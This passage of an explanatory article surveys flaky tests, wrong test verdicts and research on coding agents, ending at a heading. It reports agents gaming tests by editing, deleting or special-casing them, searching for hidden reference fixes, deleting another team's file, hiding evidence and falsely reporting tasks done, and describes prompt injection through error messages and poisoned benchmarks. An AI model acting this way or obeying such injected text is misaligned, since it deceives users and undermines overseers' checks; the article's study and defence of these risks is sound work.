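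Luo and colleagues report that Google's tests failed 1.6 million times a day on average, and that flaky tests caused 4.56% of those failures. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that a flaky test was involved in about 84% of the cases where a passing test began to fail. The rates probably differ partly because the first counts every failure, while the second counts only changes from passing to failing. A test broken by a real bug keeps failing until someone fixes the bug, so it can add many failures to the first count but only one change to the second. Micco's figure is closer to the situation of an agent that sees a test fail just after an edit. Almost 16% of Google's tests were flaky to some degree, though a small project with simple tests may have hardly any flaky tests.

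Agents may write flaky tests more often than people do, but the evidence is weak. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, searched Python test files for code that often goes with flakiness, such as random numbers, fixed delays and file access. The agents' tests scored 0.435, compared with 0.301 for the human developers' tests. The paper defines this score both as the share of tests flagged and as the number of suspicious calls per file. The second definition fits its other results better, since no single pattern appeared in more than 6% of either group, but it means a long file can score higher than a short one even if all its tests are stable. The paper also describes a plan to run 1,000 flagged tests from each group 100 times but reports no results, so reruns have not confirmed the difference.

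Reading a test often doesn't reveal whether it is flaky. Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, asked three language models, including GPT-4o, to judge tests from their source code, and the best combination of model and prompt did only slightly better than guessing. Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, collected 86 tests that had both passed and failed on the same version of a project. The source code and the test run's log, taken together, revealed a cause for only 42% of them. Gültekin and colleagues conclude that flakiness comes from how a test interacts with the program and the machine, so it is better to ask whether a particular failure was flaky.

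### What reruns can and cannot settle

A small error rate per test becomes a large one across a suite. Suppose a suite has 500 independent tests, and each fails on correct code once in 1,000 runs. The probability of at least one false failure per suite run is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. An agent that runs this suite ten times during a task has a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

Rerunning the failed tests removes nearly all of these false failures. A given test fails wrongly twice in a row only once in a million attempts, so the chance that any test in the suite does so is about 0.05%. Companies therefore rerun tests even though it takes a lot of computing time. Gültekin and colleagues cite a report that SAP, a business software company, uses 500 hours of computing time a day on reruns for the main version of one database.

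But real bugs can be intermittent too. Suppose a bug makes a test fail in 30% of runs, and the agent accepts the code if the test passes in any of three tries. The agent catches the bug only if all three runs fail, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Google let developers apply this kind of rule by marking a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only if it failed three times in a row. Micco calls this "hardly a perfect solution", because it encourages developers to ignore flakiness in their own tests.

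Requiring more passes catches more bugs but rejects more sound code. The table assumes that the test fails in 2% of runs on sound code and in 30% of runs on code with the bug:

| Rule for accepting the code | Sound code rejected | Code with the bug accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One run passes | 2% | 70% |
| Any of three runs passes | 0.0008% | 97% |
| All three runs pass | 6% | 34% |
| All ten runs pass | 18% | 3% |
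| At most three of 30 runs fail | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The last rule makes both errors rare because it uses the test's failure rate. To set the limit, the agent needs the failure rate on sound code, which it can estimate by running the test many times on the code as it was before the edit. If the rate rises sharply after the edit, the edit is the likely cause, even though the test was already flaky.

These calculations assume that each run is independent, but runs on one machine share many conditions. According to *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), stored files, job scheduling and competition from other programs can all make repeated runs alike. If a test fails because the machine is overloaded, three reruns in the next minute may fail too.

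A different machine may also hide the problem. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reports that only 62 (45%) of 137 known flaky tests gave differing results when rerun on new hardware. Of the others, 61 gave the same result in all 100 runs. Even 10,000 reruns missed some flaky tests in an earlier study that Gültekin and colleagues discuss. Identical results across many runs therefore can't prove that a test is stable, particularly on the crowded server where it will later run.

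### Repairing sound code and dismissing real bugs

An agent that believes a false failure may rewrite code that already works. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, but some developers of repair agents take precautions against it. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes FlowAgent, which Google uses to suggest a repair when a developer's change fails a test. FlowAgent skips tests that were already failing and tests known to be flaky, partly to avoid confusing developers with fixes for unrelated problems. This filter requires a history of each test's results, which a new project doesn't have.

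The opposite error is to dismiss a real failure, and there is better evidence for this one. *FeatureArc* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten agents built software features in stages, and hidden tests graded each stage. The agent's own last test run failed in 367 stages. In 321 of these (87.5%), the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. The obvious way to check is to run the same test on the code the agent started from, but the agent had done this in only 23 of the 321 stages.

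Some of those dismissals were probably right, because 45% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests for the new feature. But about 201 stages failed them. The agent had accepted its test failure as genuine in at most 46 of those, so at least 155 of the 321 dismissals (48%) were in stages that failed the hidden tests. Some of these dismissals may still have been right, because the failure the agent dismissed may have had a different cause from the hidden test failure.

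A failure that existed before the agent's latest edit can still be the agent's fault. In *FeatureArc*, every stage after the first began with code that the agent had already changed, and defects from earlier stages contributed to 73% of failures in later ones. Running the test on the code from just before the latest edit shows whether that edit caused the failure. To find out whether the agent caused it earlier, the developer has to run the test on the version from before the agent began.

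Even a confirmed flaky test may point to a real bug. In 24% of the fixes that Luo and colleagues examined, developers changed the program, with or without changing the test, and 94% of those changes fixed a bug in the program. Deleting the test or loosening it until it stopped failing would have left the bug in place. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025), a study of automatic repair at Uber, includes an example of a language model loosening a test in this way.

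The test in that example checked that a program called a certain function, but the test sometimes finished before the call happened. Given only the test's code, the model changed the test so that it would pass even without the call. This stopped the flakiness, but the test could no longer detect a missing call. FlakyGuard also gives the model the relevant parts of the program, and with these the model made the test wait for the call. Over six months, FlakyGuard repaired 47.6% of the flaky tests whose failures it could reproduce, and developers accepted 51.8% of the fixes.

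FlakyGuard accepts a repair only if the test then passes as many runs as it took to reproduce the failure, 1,000 by default. A weakened test would also pass, so a person still has to check what the repaired test would catch. FlakyGuard prompts the model to change only the test, so it cannot repair the code under test, which Luo and colleagues found was part of the fix in a quarter of their cases.

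### Faults in the test harness

The test harness is the set of scripts and tools that start the program, run the tests and report the outcome. A fault in the harness can produce the same wrong result every time, so it doesn't look like flakiness.

TinyMonOS, an operating system written by an agent, provides two examples. In one, a test script waited for a startup message from the emulated machine, but the emulator had discarded the message because it arrived before the script connected. The script timed out even though the machine was working, and the agent first suspected the operating system. In the other, a screen recorder expected 320 by 200 pixel pictures but received 640 by 400 ones, so the recording was distorted. The agent blamed a file it thought it had read too early. Its first fix made the recorder reject every picture, which left an empty video.

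Monperrus advises agents to validate a check on a working system before trusting its failures. If the startup test also times out on a version known to work, the test is at fault. For `is_leap`, the agent could run a failing test on Python's `calendar.isleap`. A check that always passes should be run on a version known to be wrong, such as the rule-of-four function with the year 1900.

Monperrus also recommends counting a missing verdict as a failure, because a crashed harness may print nothing. A cleanup script that stops every process with a certain name can also stop the test run, and the result looks exactly like that of a broken program.

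Sometimes the test runs correctly but the text describing the result is wrong. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) is about the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for an agent. This code may leave out that a search covered only some of the files, or that a list was cut short. If a test tool shows the first 20 failures without indicating that there are more, an agent could think it has only 20 tests left to fix. The paper includes instructions for auditing every such piece of code by comparing its text with what the tool did.

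The machine that runs the tests can also change a verdict. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, re-ran 1,929 archived evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and uses benchmark scores to choose among versions. They graded each patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. In 23 cases, all six new verdicts disagreed with the archived one. Seven of those disagreements disappeared on a second machine, so six matching runs on one machine did not guarantee the same result on another. Rebuilding the software environment also changed 16 of the 1,929 majority verdicts (0.83%).

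None of this changed which version of the agent ranked first. The winner had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so a few changed verdicts could not reverse their order. But when an agent is working on one task, a single wrong verdict can lead it to fix the wrong thing. During training, a wrong verdict also produces a wrong reward, which a later section covers.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the test system and the environment before blaming the agent's code. This involves rerunning the test on the same code with one other thing changed, such as the machine or the harness, and checking whether the failure persists.

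### When someone else controls the result

The wrong results so far have been accidental, but an attacker who controls a test file, a build server or a benchmark can choose which result the agent receives, or use the output to influence what the agent does next.

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the second danger. In the experiments, an attacker controlled one component of a shared project, such as a service, a test harness or a build job, but had no direct access to the agent's computer. The component's error messages contained instructions to do something the attacker had no right to request. Five models working in a simple research agent carried out the instructions in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). The attack succeeded less often against the commercial agents Codex (61.3%) and Claude Code (58.7%). All 3,000 trials used versions of one small application, so they show that agents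 are vulnerable but not how often real projects are at risk.

Agents were much more likely to obey an instruction when it arrived as feedback on something they had just done. Fu and colleagues placed identical text in three locations and measured how often the agent followed it:

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A file in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
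| A log of the running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message in response to the agent's action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The habit that makes test feedback useful, reading a failure and acting on it, also exposes the agent to this kind of attack.

An attacker can also corrupt the tests that an agent uses to improve itself. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave harmful benchmarks to three coding agents that modify their own instructions or tools according to their scores. In some settings, later versions of the agents wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks unrelated to the benchmark. The effect often persisted through further rounds of improvement on clean benchmarks. It depended heavily on the model and the agent's design, and for one of the three agents, Roesner and Kohno had to alter an internal prompt before the attack worked. The defences they tried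 only partly worked.

Reruns do not help against either attack. Take the bug that makes a test fail in 30% of runs, and suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker has taken over the build server and made it report a pass every time. If the server is honest, the bug has only a 2.8% chance of passing ten runs in a row. Including the possibility of an attack raises this to 7.7%:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.077

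After 100 runs it is still 5%, and more runs can't lower it further, because a forged pass repeats as reliably as a true one. A harmful benchmark is even harder to detect by rerunning the tests, because its results may be entirely accurate and the problem is what its tests reward.

### Protecting the result

One defence is to run the final tests in a clean, isolated environment that the agent has not touched. Ding and colleagues used a new container (a sealed-off copy of the software that a program needs) for every run, with no network access. Starting afresh removes leftover files and processes, which also prevents some flakiness. Cutting off the network keeps outside services from changing the result.

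However, isolation can cause false rejects. A correct patch may need a different version of a software package from the one the gold patch uses, and that version can't be downloaded without a network. Ding and colleagues picked a group of tasks where this seemed likely, and found that an offline setup containing only the gold patch's packages rejected 6 of 15 patches that the benchmark had accepted. All six passed once their own packages were available. In a broader sample of 59 patches written in Go, turning off the network alone caused no rejections, but the sample is too small to rule out a rejection rate of up to about 5%. A developer who isolates the tests should therefore supply the packages that the agent's patch needs, after checking that they come from a trusted source and don't contain the solution.

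Test files need protection as well. The Darwin Gödel Machine's grader removes an agent's edits to test files before running the tests, so the agent can't pass by weakening an assertion. An agent may have good reasons to edit tests, such as a changed specification, and a person can review those edits separately.

Protecting the files isn't enough if the agent's code runs alongside the tests and can interfere with them. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) proposes privilege separation, which gives the agent's work and the grading different permissions so the agent's code can't reach the parts that decide the verdict. The paper compares several benchmark frameworks that run the agent's code to grade it. Only SplitBench is designed to prevent forged test outcomes, interference between test cases, and malicious evidence.

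The developer also needs to know that a reported pass belongs to the code in question. A test server can record which version of the code and tests it ran, the command it used and the result, then sign the record with a digital key that neither the agent nor the tested code can read. Anyone can later verify that the record came from that server and hasn't been altered, so an agent can't present text from its own terminal, or a pass from an older version, as the official result. An attacker who controls the server can still make it sign false results, so for an important change the developer can ask for a matching result from a second server under separate control.

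None of these measures stops an agent from obeying instructions in test output. To avoid that, the agent has to treat the output as data. A failure message can be evidence that the program couldn't read a file, but only the user can authorize the agent to change the file's permissions, send a password or turn off a check.

Instructions in the prompt do not reliably stop these attacks. When Fu and colleagues added general security warnings, most attacks still succeeded. Explicit rules against particular operations stopped far more, but also made the agents refuse many legitimate requests. Fu and colleagues suggest enforcing the limits outside the model, by tracking which component each piece of feedback came from and checking sensitive actions against what that component is allowed to request. They did not build or test such a system.

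## How often do agents game their tests, and do they say so?

An agent can make a test result misleading without an attacker's help, by special-casing the test inputs, editing the tests or finding the answer on the machine. Researchers have trouble counting how often this happens, because a gamed pass looks like any other pass. The gap SpecBench measures between visible and held-out scores doesn't show how often it happens either, because honest failures also widen that gap. Two benchmarks from 2025 avoid this problem by setting tasks in which gaming leaves evidence.

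### Two ways to make gaming measurable

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, wrote tests that contradict the specification, so a correct program has to fail them. They started from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in one of two ways. For the leap-year function, the two versions might look like this:

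```python
# One-off version: one expected value changed
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(1900) == True

# Conflicting version: a contradictory copy added
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(1900) == False
assert is_leap(1900) == True
```

The agent can read and edit the tests, and it gets up to ten submissions with feedback on what failed. Its instructions are to put the specification first and leave the tests unchanged. Any pass therefore breaks the instructions, so the share of tasks passed is the gaming rate, which would ideally be zero.

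An agent can pass the one-off version without a trick, by mistaking the altered test for the real requirement and writing the rule-of-four function. The conflicting version rules this out, because no ordinary function can return two different answers for the same input. Zhong and colleagues ran the altered SWE-bench tests on the gold patch and on an empty patch, and dropped any test that either patch passed. They had no reference solutions for LiveCodeBench, so they didn't check those alterations in the same way.

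In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) kept the tasks solvable and made gaming easy. They gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, each in a folder containing the test cases, their answers and the script that runs the tests. The agent had ten minutes and could change any file. To detect gaming, they looked for edits to the test files, ran held-out tests, and asked language models to judge each program. A person then reviewed the programs that any of these methods flagged.

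Nine of the problems were unfair. Some had many valid answers but tests that accepted only one, and others had tests that violated the problem's own rules. Gabor and colleagues counted these nine separately. The problems work much like ImpossibleBench tasks, except that their flaws were accidental.

### The rates in 2025

The table gives the number of EvilGenie problems on which each agent hard-coded answers or altered the tests. A partial solution follows some general method but cannot solve the whole problem, such as a program that computes the answer for small inputs and prints 0 for all large ones.

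| Agent | Gamed, fair problems (of 145) | Partial solution, fair problems | Gamed, unfair problems (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Gabor and colleagues don't count partial solutions as reward hacking, since they may be the best an agent can do. Counting them would raise Claude Code's rate on the fair problems from 2% to 23%. Gabor and colleagues also left out five runs in which Gemini deleted the test files after passing, apparently to tidy up.

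The rates in ImpossibleBench were far higher. Five leading models passed between 39% and 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, and GPT-5 had the highest rate. GPT-5 also passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems.

GPT-5 gamed few of EvilGenie's fair problems partly because it could solve most of them. It solved 112 honestly, which left 33 where gaming would have helped, and it gamed one of those, or 3%. That is close to its 2.9% on the impossible contest problems, although one case in 33 is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Gaming rates differ more between contest problems and real projects. Zhong and colleagues gave agents more tools and files on the SWE-bench tasks, which come from real projects. Issue reports also tend to define the right behaviour less exactly than contest problems do, which may make it easier for agents to treat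 a strange test as a requirement.

The models also gamed the tests in different ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their gamed passes on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 spread their attempts over four types: editing tests, special-casing inputs, changing how the program's results compare with other values, and returning a different answer when the same call was repeated. Making the tests read-only therefore worked well against Claude Opus 4.1 but didn't prevent the other types. Hiding the tests cut gaming to almost nothing, but the agents solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

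### How well can anyone detect it?

Zhong and colleagues knew that every pass was illegitimate, so they could measure what share a language model would catch by reading the transcripts. The models caught 86% to 89% on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where the code is longer and an odd change is easier to justify.

Held-out tests were an unreliable way to detect gaming in EvilGenie. A rule flagging any program that passes the visible tests but fails a held-out one would have caught two of the five gamed runs on fair problems. Two others failed the visible tests as well, so they looked like ordinary failures, and one passed every test. The rule would also have flagged four honest attempts that missed an edge case or ran too slowly. Held-out tests measure only whether a program is correct, so they can miss gaming in a correct program and flag an honest mistake.

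Gabor and colleagues found that the language-model judges were much more effective in clear cases. But people reviewed only the 27 problems that at least one method had flagged and a sample of the rest, so a shortcut that no method flagged would probably have counted as honest work.

Long transcripts make gaming harder for judges to spot. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a Meta benchmark in which a model must pick out the gaming commands in 169 transcripts of research agents. A typical transcript has more than a million characters, and the median number of gaming commands is one. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 65 out of 100, a measure that falls when a model flags legitimate commands or misses gaming ones. Most of the transcripts contain gaming that the researchers inserted, which may be easier or harder to spot than gaming that occurs naturally. Even so, a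 low measured rate of gaming on long tasks may partly reflect gaming that the monitors missed.

### Newer models

In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. METR published no percentage, but it showed how much the cheating affected its main measurement, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

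| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a strong model. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

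*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studied one kind of gaming, in which the agent searches for the reference fix instead of working it out. Gui ran nine models three times on each of 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents could only read files and propose a fix. Gui had removed later versions of the code and cut off the network, so a search could not succeed, but the transcripts show which agents tried.

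Nearly every model searched for later versions of the project's code. Agents usually began with honest work and started searching when it stalled. They looked first in the project's history, then in the version-control system's internal storage, and finally across the rest of the machine. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. The only possibly suspicious thing Kimi K2.7 did on those ten was check installed packages while repairing a build, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Across all 20 tasks, that check was also the only thing Gui recorded for Claude Opus 4.8. Gui could not test OpenAI's models because they did not work with the study's software.

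These results are evidence of what agents try, but Gui's definition of cheating is broad. It includes listing the source code installed on the machine and trying to download the current version of a project. Gui's description of the instructions mentions no rule against either, and a developer with a real bug would often be pleased if an agent found an existing fix. Looking for one becomes cheating when the task is meant to test whether the agent can write the fix itself. Searching the whole disk is more serious in both tests and real work, because on a developer's own computer it would reach other projects and passwords.

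The AI security company Gray Swan published the most recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds results for models that the tracker's front page leaves out.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
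|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the uncertainty is large. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to the models next to it in the table means little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for errors of this size to explain.

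Gray Swan's scenarios go well beyond tests. In one, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. The percentages therefore don't show how often a model special-cases test inputs. They are better evidence of how a model behaves in general when a forbidden shortcut would complete the job. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks.

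### What raises the rate

Difficulty is the most consistent factor in whether agents game their tests. In EvilGenie, agents gamed the tests in five of 435 attempts at fair problems (1%) and nine of 27 at unfair ones (33%). In Gui's study, the only two tasks on which agents did no searching were among the easiest: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label for an image format. Gui measured difficulty by how much a model's score varied between runs, so the study leaves out tasks that models never solve. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) adds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or an easier route is blocked.

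#### Instructions

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting contest problems. All four forbade editing the tests. The loosest also told the agent to pass every test. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to shape its code around such a test. GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect how many of the original problems the models solved.

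The strict prompt reduced gaming much less on real projects. GPT-5 gamed 66% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with a loose prompt and 54% with a strict one, and Claude Opus 4.1 went from 55% to 50%. So the 1% result applies to short, self-contained problems, where the contradiction is easy to see. On a large project, an instruction to report wrong tests can help only if the agent notices that a test is wrong.

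Banning some forms of cheating can also shift agents towards others. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges. A prompt that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the evaluation system. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts that a program can detect and varies how much information the prompt gives about them, so it can test whether a warning also prevents shortcuts it doesn't cover.

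#### Examples from other agents

Agents often work from code that other agents wrote, and they can pick up shortcuts from it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models until the models gamed their tests. They then gave other agents programs from these models that had passed the tests, as examples to consult while solving different problems.

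Hu and colleagues counted a submission as gamed only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check that the trick couldn't affect. After five examples of a trick that alters how the test tool reports its results, these were the shares of gamed submissions:

| Agent's model | Gamed submissions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% |
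| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% |

The table doesn't count agents that copied the trick but also solved the problem, so copying may have been more common than it shows. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was only 15.2% with five examples of a cruder trick, which ends the test run early. Hu and colleagues think the first trick spreads more easily because it sits in a separate file that looks like part of the project's test setup. An agent may copy such a file because it thinks it is a project convention, without any plan to cheat, but the developer still receives a broken program with a passing result.

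The shortcut could also outlast the agent that introduced it. Hu and colleagues set up chains in which each agent saw accepted programs only from the agent before it. Across all the problems, honest solutions gradually replaced the gamed ones. On problems that an agent could solve at most half the time, there were fewer honest solutions to copy, and the shortcut persisted in several chains. When the chain began with the cruder trick, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents used it much more often as the chain went on, and they justified it in the code more often and more persuasively.

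#### Knowing that it is a test

Some agents recognise a benchmark and act on it. In one of Gui's runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks are often built by copying a project and reverting it to an earlier version, so the fix might still be there, and searched for it. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. In a tentative test from November 2026, by contrast, Claude Fable 5.2 took fewer shortcuts when told it was being measured. If that result holds, benchmarks will understate how often the model takes shortcuts in ordinary use.

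### Why the rates disagree, and whether stronger models game more

Researchers use different denominators to calculate how often agents game their tests. In the baseline runs that Kouremetis describes, models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the challenges without cheating. Cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs, but 37% of all passes. The first figure is how often a user would receive a cheated pass, and the second is how likely a given pass is to be cheated. The studies also differ in what they count, since ImpossibleBench includes only successful gaming, whereas Gui counts attempts that could not have worked.

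The amount of honest success also matters. If an agent games its tests only when it is stuck, then

gaming rate = P(stuck) × P(games the tests | stuck)

Models get stuck on every ImpossibleBench task, because nobody can solve them. On an ordinary benchmark, models get stuck less often as they improve. Suppose an older model gets stuck on 50 of 100 tasks and games the tests on 20% of those, while a newer one gets stuck on 10 and games the tests on half of them. The measured rate of gaming falls from 10% to 5%, although the newer model is more than twice as likely to game the tests when stuck. On harder tasks where both always get stuck, the rates would be 20% and 50%.

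The evidence on whether stronger models game tests more is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally gamed more of the impossible SWE-bench tasks, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 gamed fewer than the older Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in gaming over time on EvilGenie's fixed set of problems, and a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models. They warn that models may now be gaming harder tasks than the ones in EvilGenie.

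A more capable model can also be less willing to game its tests. Most of the open-weight models that Hu and colleagues tested hardly ever adopted the trick, but some of them may not have understood it or been able to use it. GPT-5.5 is strong enough that it must have been able to, so its rate of 0.2% suggests that it was unwilling. The rate fell from 73.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 15.7% for Opus 5, and in Gray Swan's scenarios it fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. A developer's training choices can evidently change the rate faster than capability does.

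A falling rate could also mean that models are getting better at hiding their cheating. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because monitors that caught this would probably catch worse behavior. It wrote that a future model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that it rarely cheats or that it cheats in ways Gray Swan's checks miss. Gray Swan's researchers do keep their scenarios private, so a developer is unlikely to have trained a model to pass them.

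### What the user hears about it

A shortcut does less harm if the agent admits to it. If an agent writes "I could not fix this test, so I removed it", the user knows that the task is unfinished and that the test is gone. The strictest ImpossibleBench prompt works partly because it allows the agent to finish with such an admission.

Agents that game their tests often don't admit it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. METR lists concealing misbehaviour among GPT-5.6 Sol's faults, and OpenAI shared incidents with METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. R&D World quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 as acknowledging cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating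 research results".

None of this shows how often agents mislead ordinary users. The best evidence on that is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce. It examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. A language model checked each session for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means making misleading or overconfident claims, such as declaring an incomplete task done. Monitor evasion means weakening tests, review or other checks without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences.

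| Severe cases | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent could not convert one of them, so it deleted the test, noted this in its reasoning, and told the user "Integration Tests Converted ✅". In other sessions, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then disabled them without saying so.

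Zhang puts the rate of severe overselling at around 2%, but that applies only to the public sessions. Across both collections, it is about 1%. A developer who runs 20 sessions a day would see a severe case roughly every three working days at the SWE-chat rate, and every 50 working days at Transluce's. It's unclear from the page why the rates differ so much. The sessions involved different users, tasks and models, and Zhang warns against comparing the models with one another for the same reason.

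The true rate of misleading claims is probably higher than the table suggests. Zhang tuned the judge to avoid false alarms in severe cases, and the table leaves out everything milder. The judge is also given only the transcript, so if an agent reports success because it passed tests that were too weak, the session can look honest throughout. A claim that contradicts the agent's own files, as in one of Ma and colleagues' GPT runs, is easier to catch.

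An agent's reasoning doesn't always reveal that it gamed its tests. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the reasoning of their trained models with the code they submitted. In their reasoning, the two Qwen models hid the trick or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of gamed submissions. The Llama and Gemma models did so in nearly all of theirs, even though nothing in the training had rewarded concealment. These were small models that the researchers had steered towards gaming, so the percentages may not apply to commercial agents. But the tricks were visible in the submitted files, so a reviewer could have found them there by ignoring the agent's explanation and reading the code.

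## What does training on test results teach a model?

Training on test results can make a model better at programming, better at gaming tests, or both, since every pass earns the same reward. The harm from wrong test results depends mostly on whether the model can learn to cause them. A single weakness in a test suite can therefore ruin a model, even though a suite that is often wrong can still train a good one.

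### Errors that strike at random

Let *a* be a suite's false-accept rate, *b* its false-reject rate and P(correct) the probability that the model's program is correct. If the suite makes these errors at the same rates whatever the program looks like, then

expected reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × P(correct)

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, a model that succeeds 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.38. If it improves to 50%, its average reward rises by 0.07, to 0.45. With a perfect test suite, the reward would have risen by 0.10, so the errors weaken the signal by 30% but don't change its direction.

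*GRPO*, a widely used training algorithm, subtracts the average reward from each program's reward, as in the leap-year example. When the average is 0.38, a correct program still scores 0.42 above it and a wrong one 0.28 below it.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes how this affects a whole training run. If 1 − *a* − *b* is above zero, the model gradually stops giving wrong answers, and noise mainly affects how long that takes. At zero, the model learns nothing. Below zero, wrong programs pass more often than correct ones, so training makes the model worse.

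In practice, models tolerate a lot of random noise in their rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training the open model Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, with randomly corrupted rewards. The model's scores stayed within one percentage point of those from clean rewards at up to 20% noise, and within about two points at 30%. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, a model's maths score rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though researchers had flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%.

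For some models, incorrect rewards do more harm than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped. The theory predicts only slower learning in that case, since 1 − *a* − *b* is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. False accepts also did more harm than false rejects at the same value of 1 − *a* − *b*. Even when errors only slow learning, a developer with a fixed computing budget may have to stop before the slower run catches up, and end up with a worse model.

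### Errors the model can learn to cause

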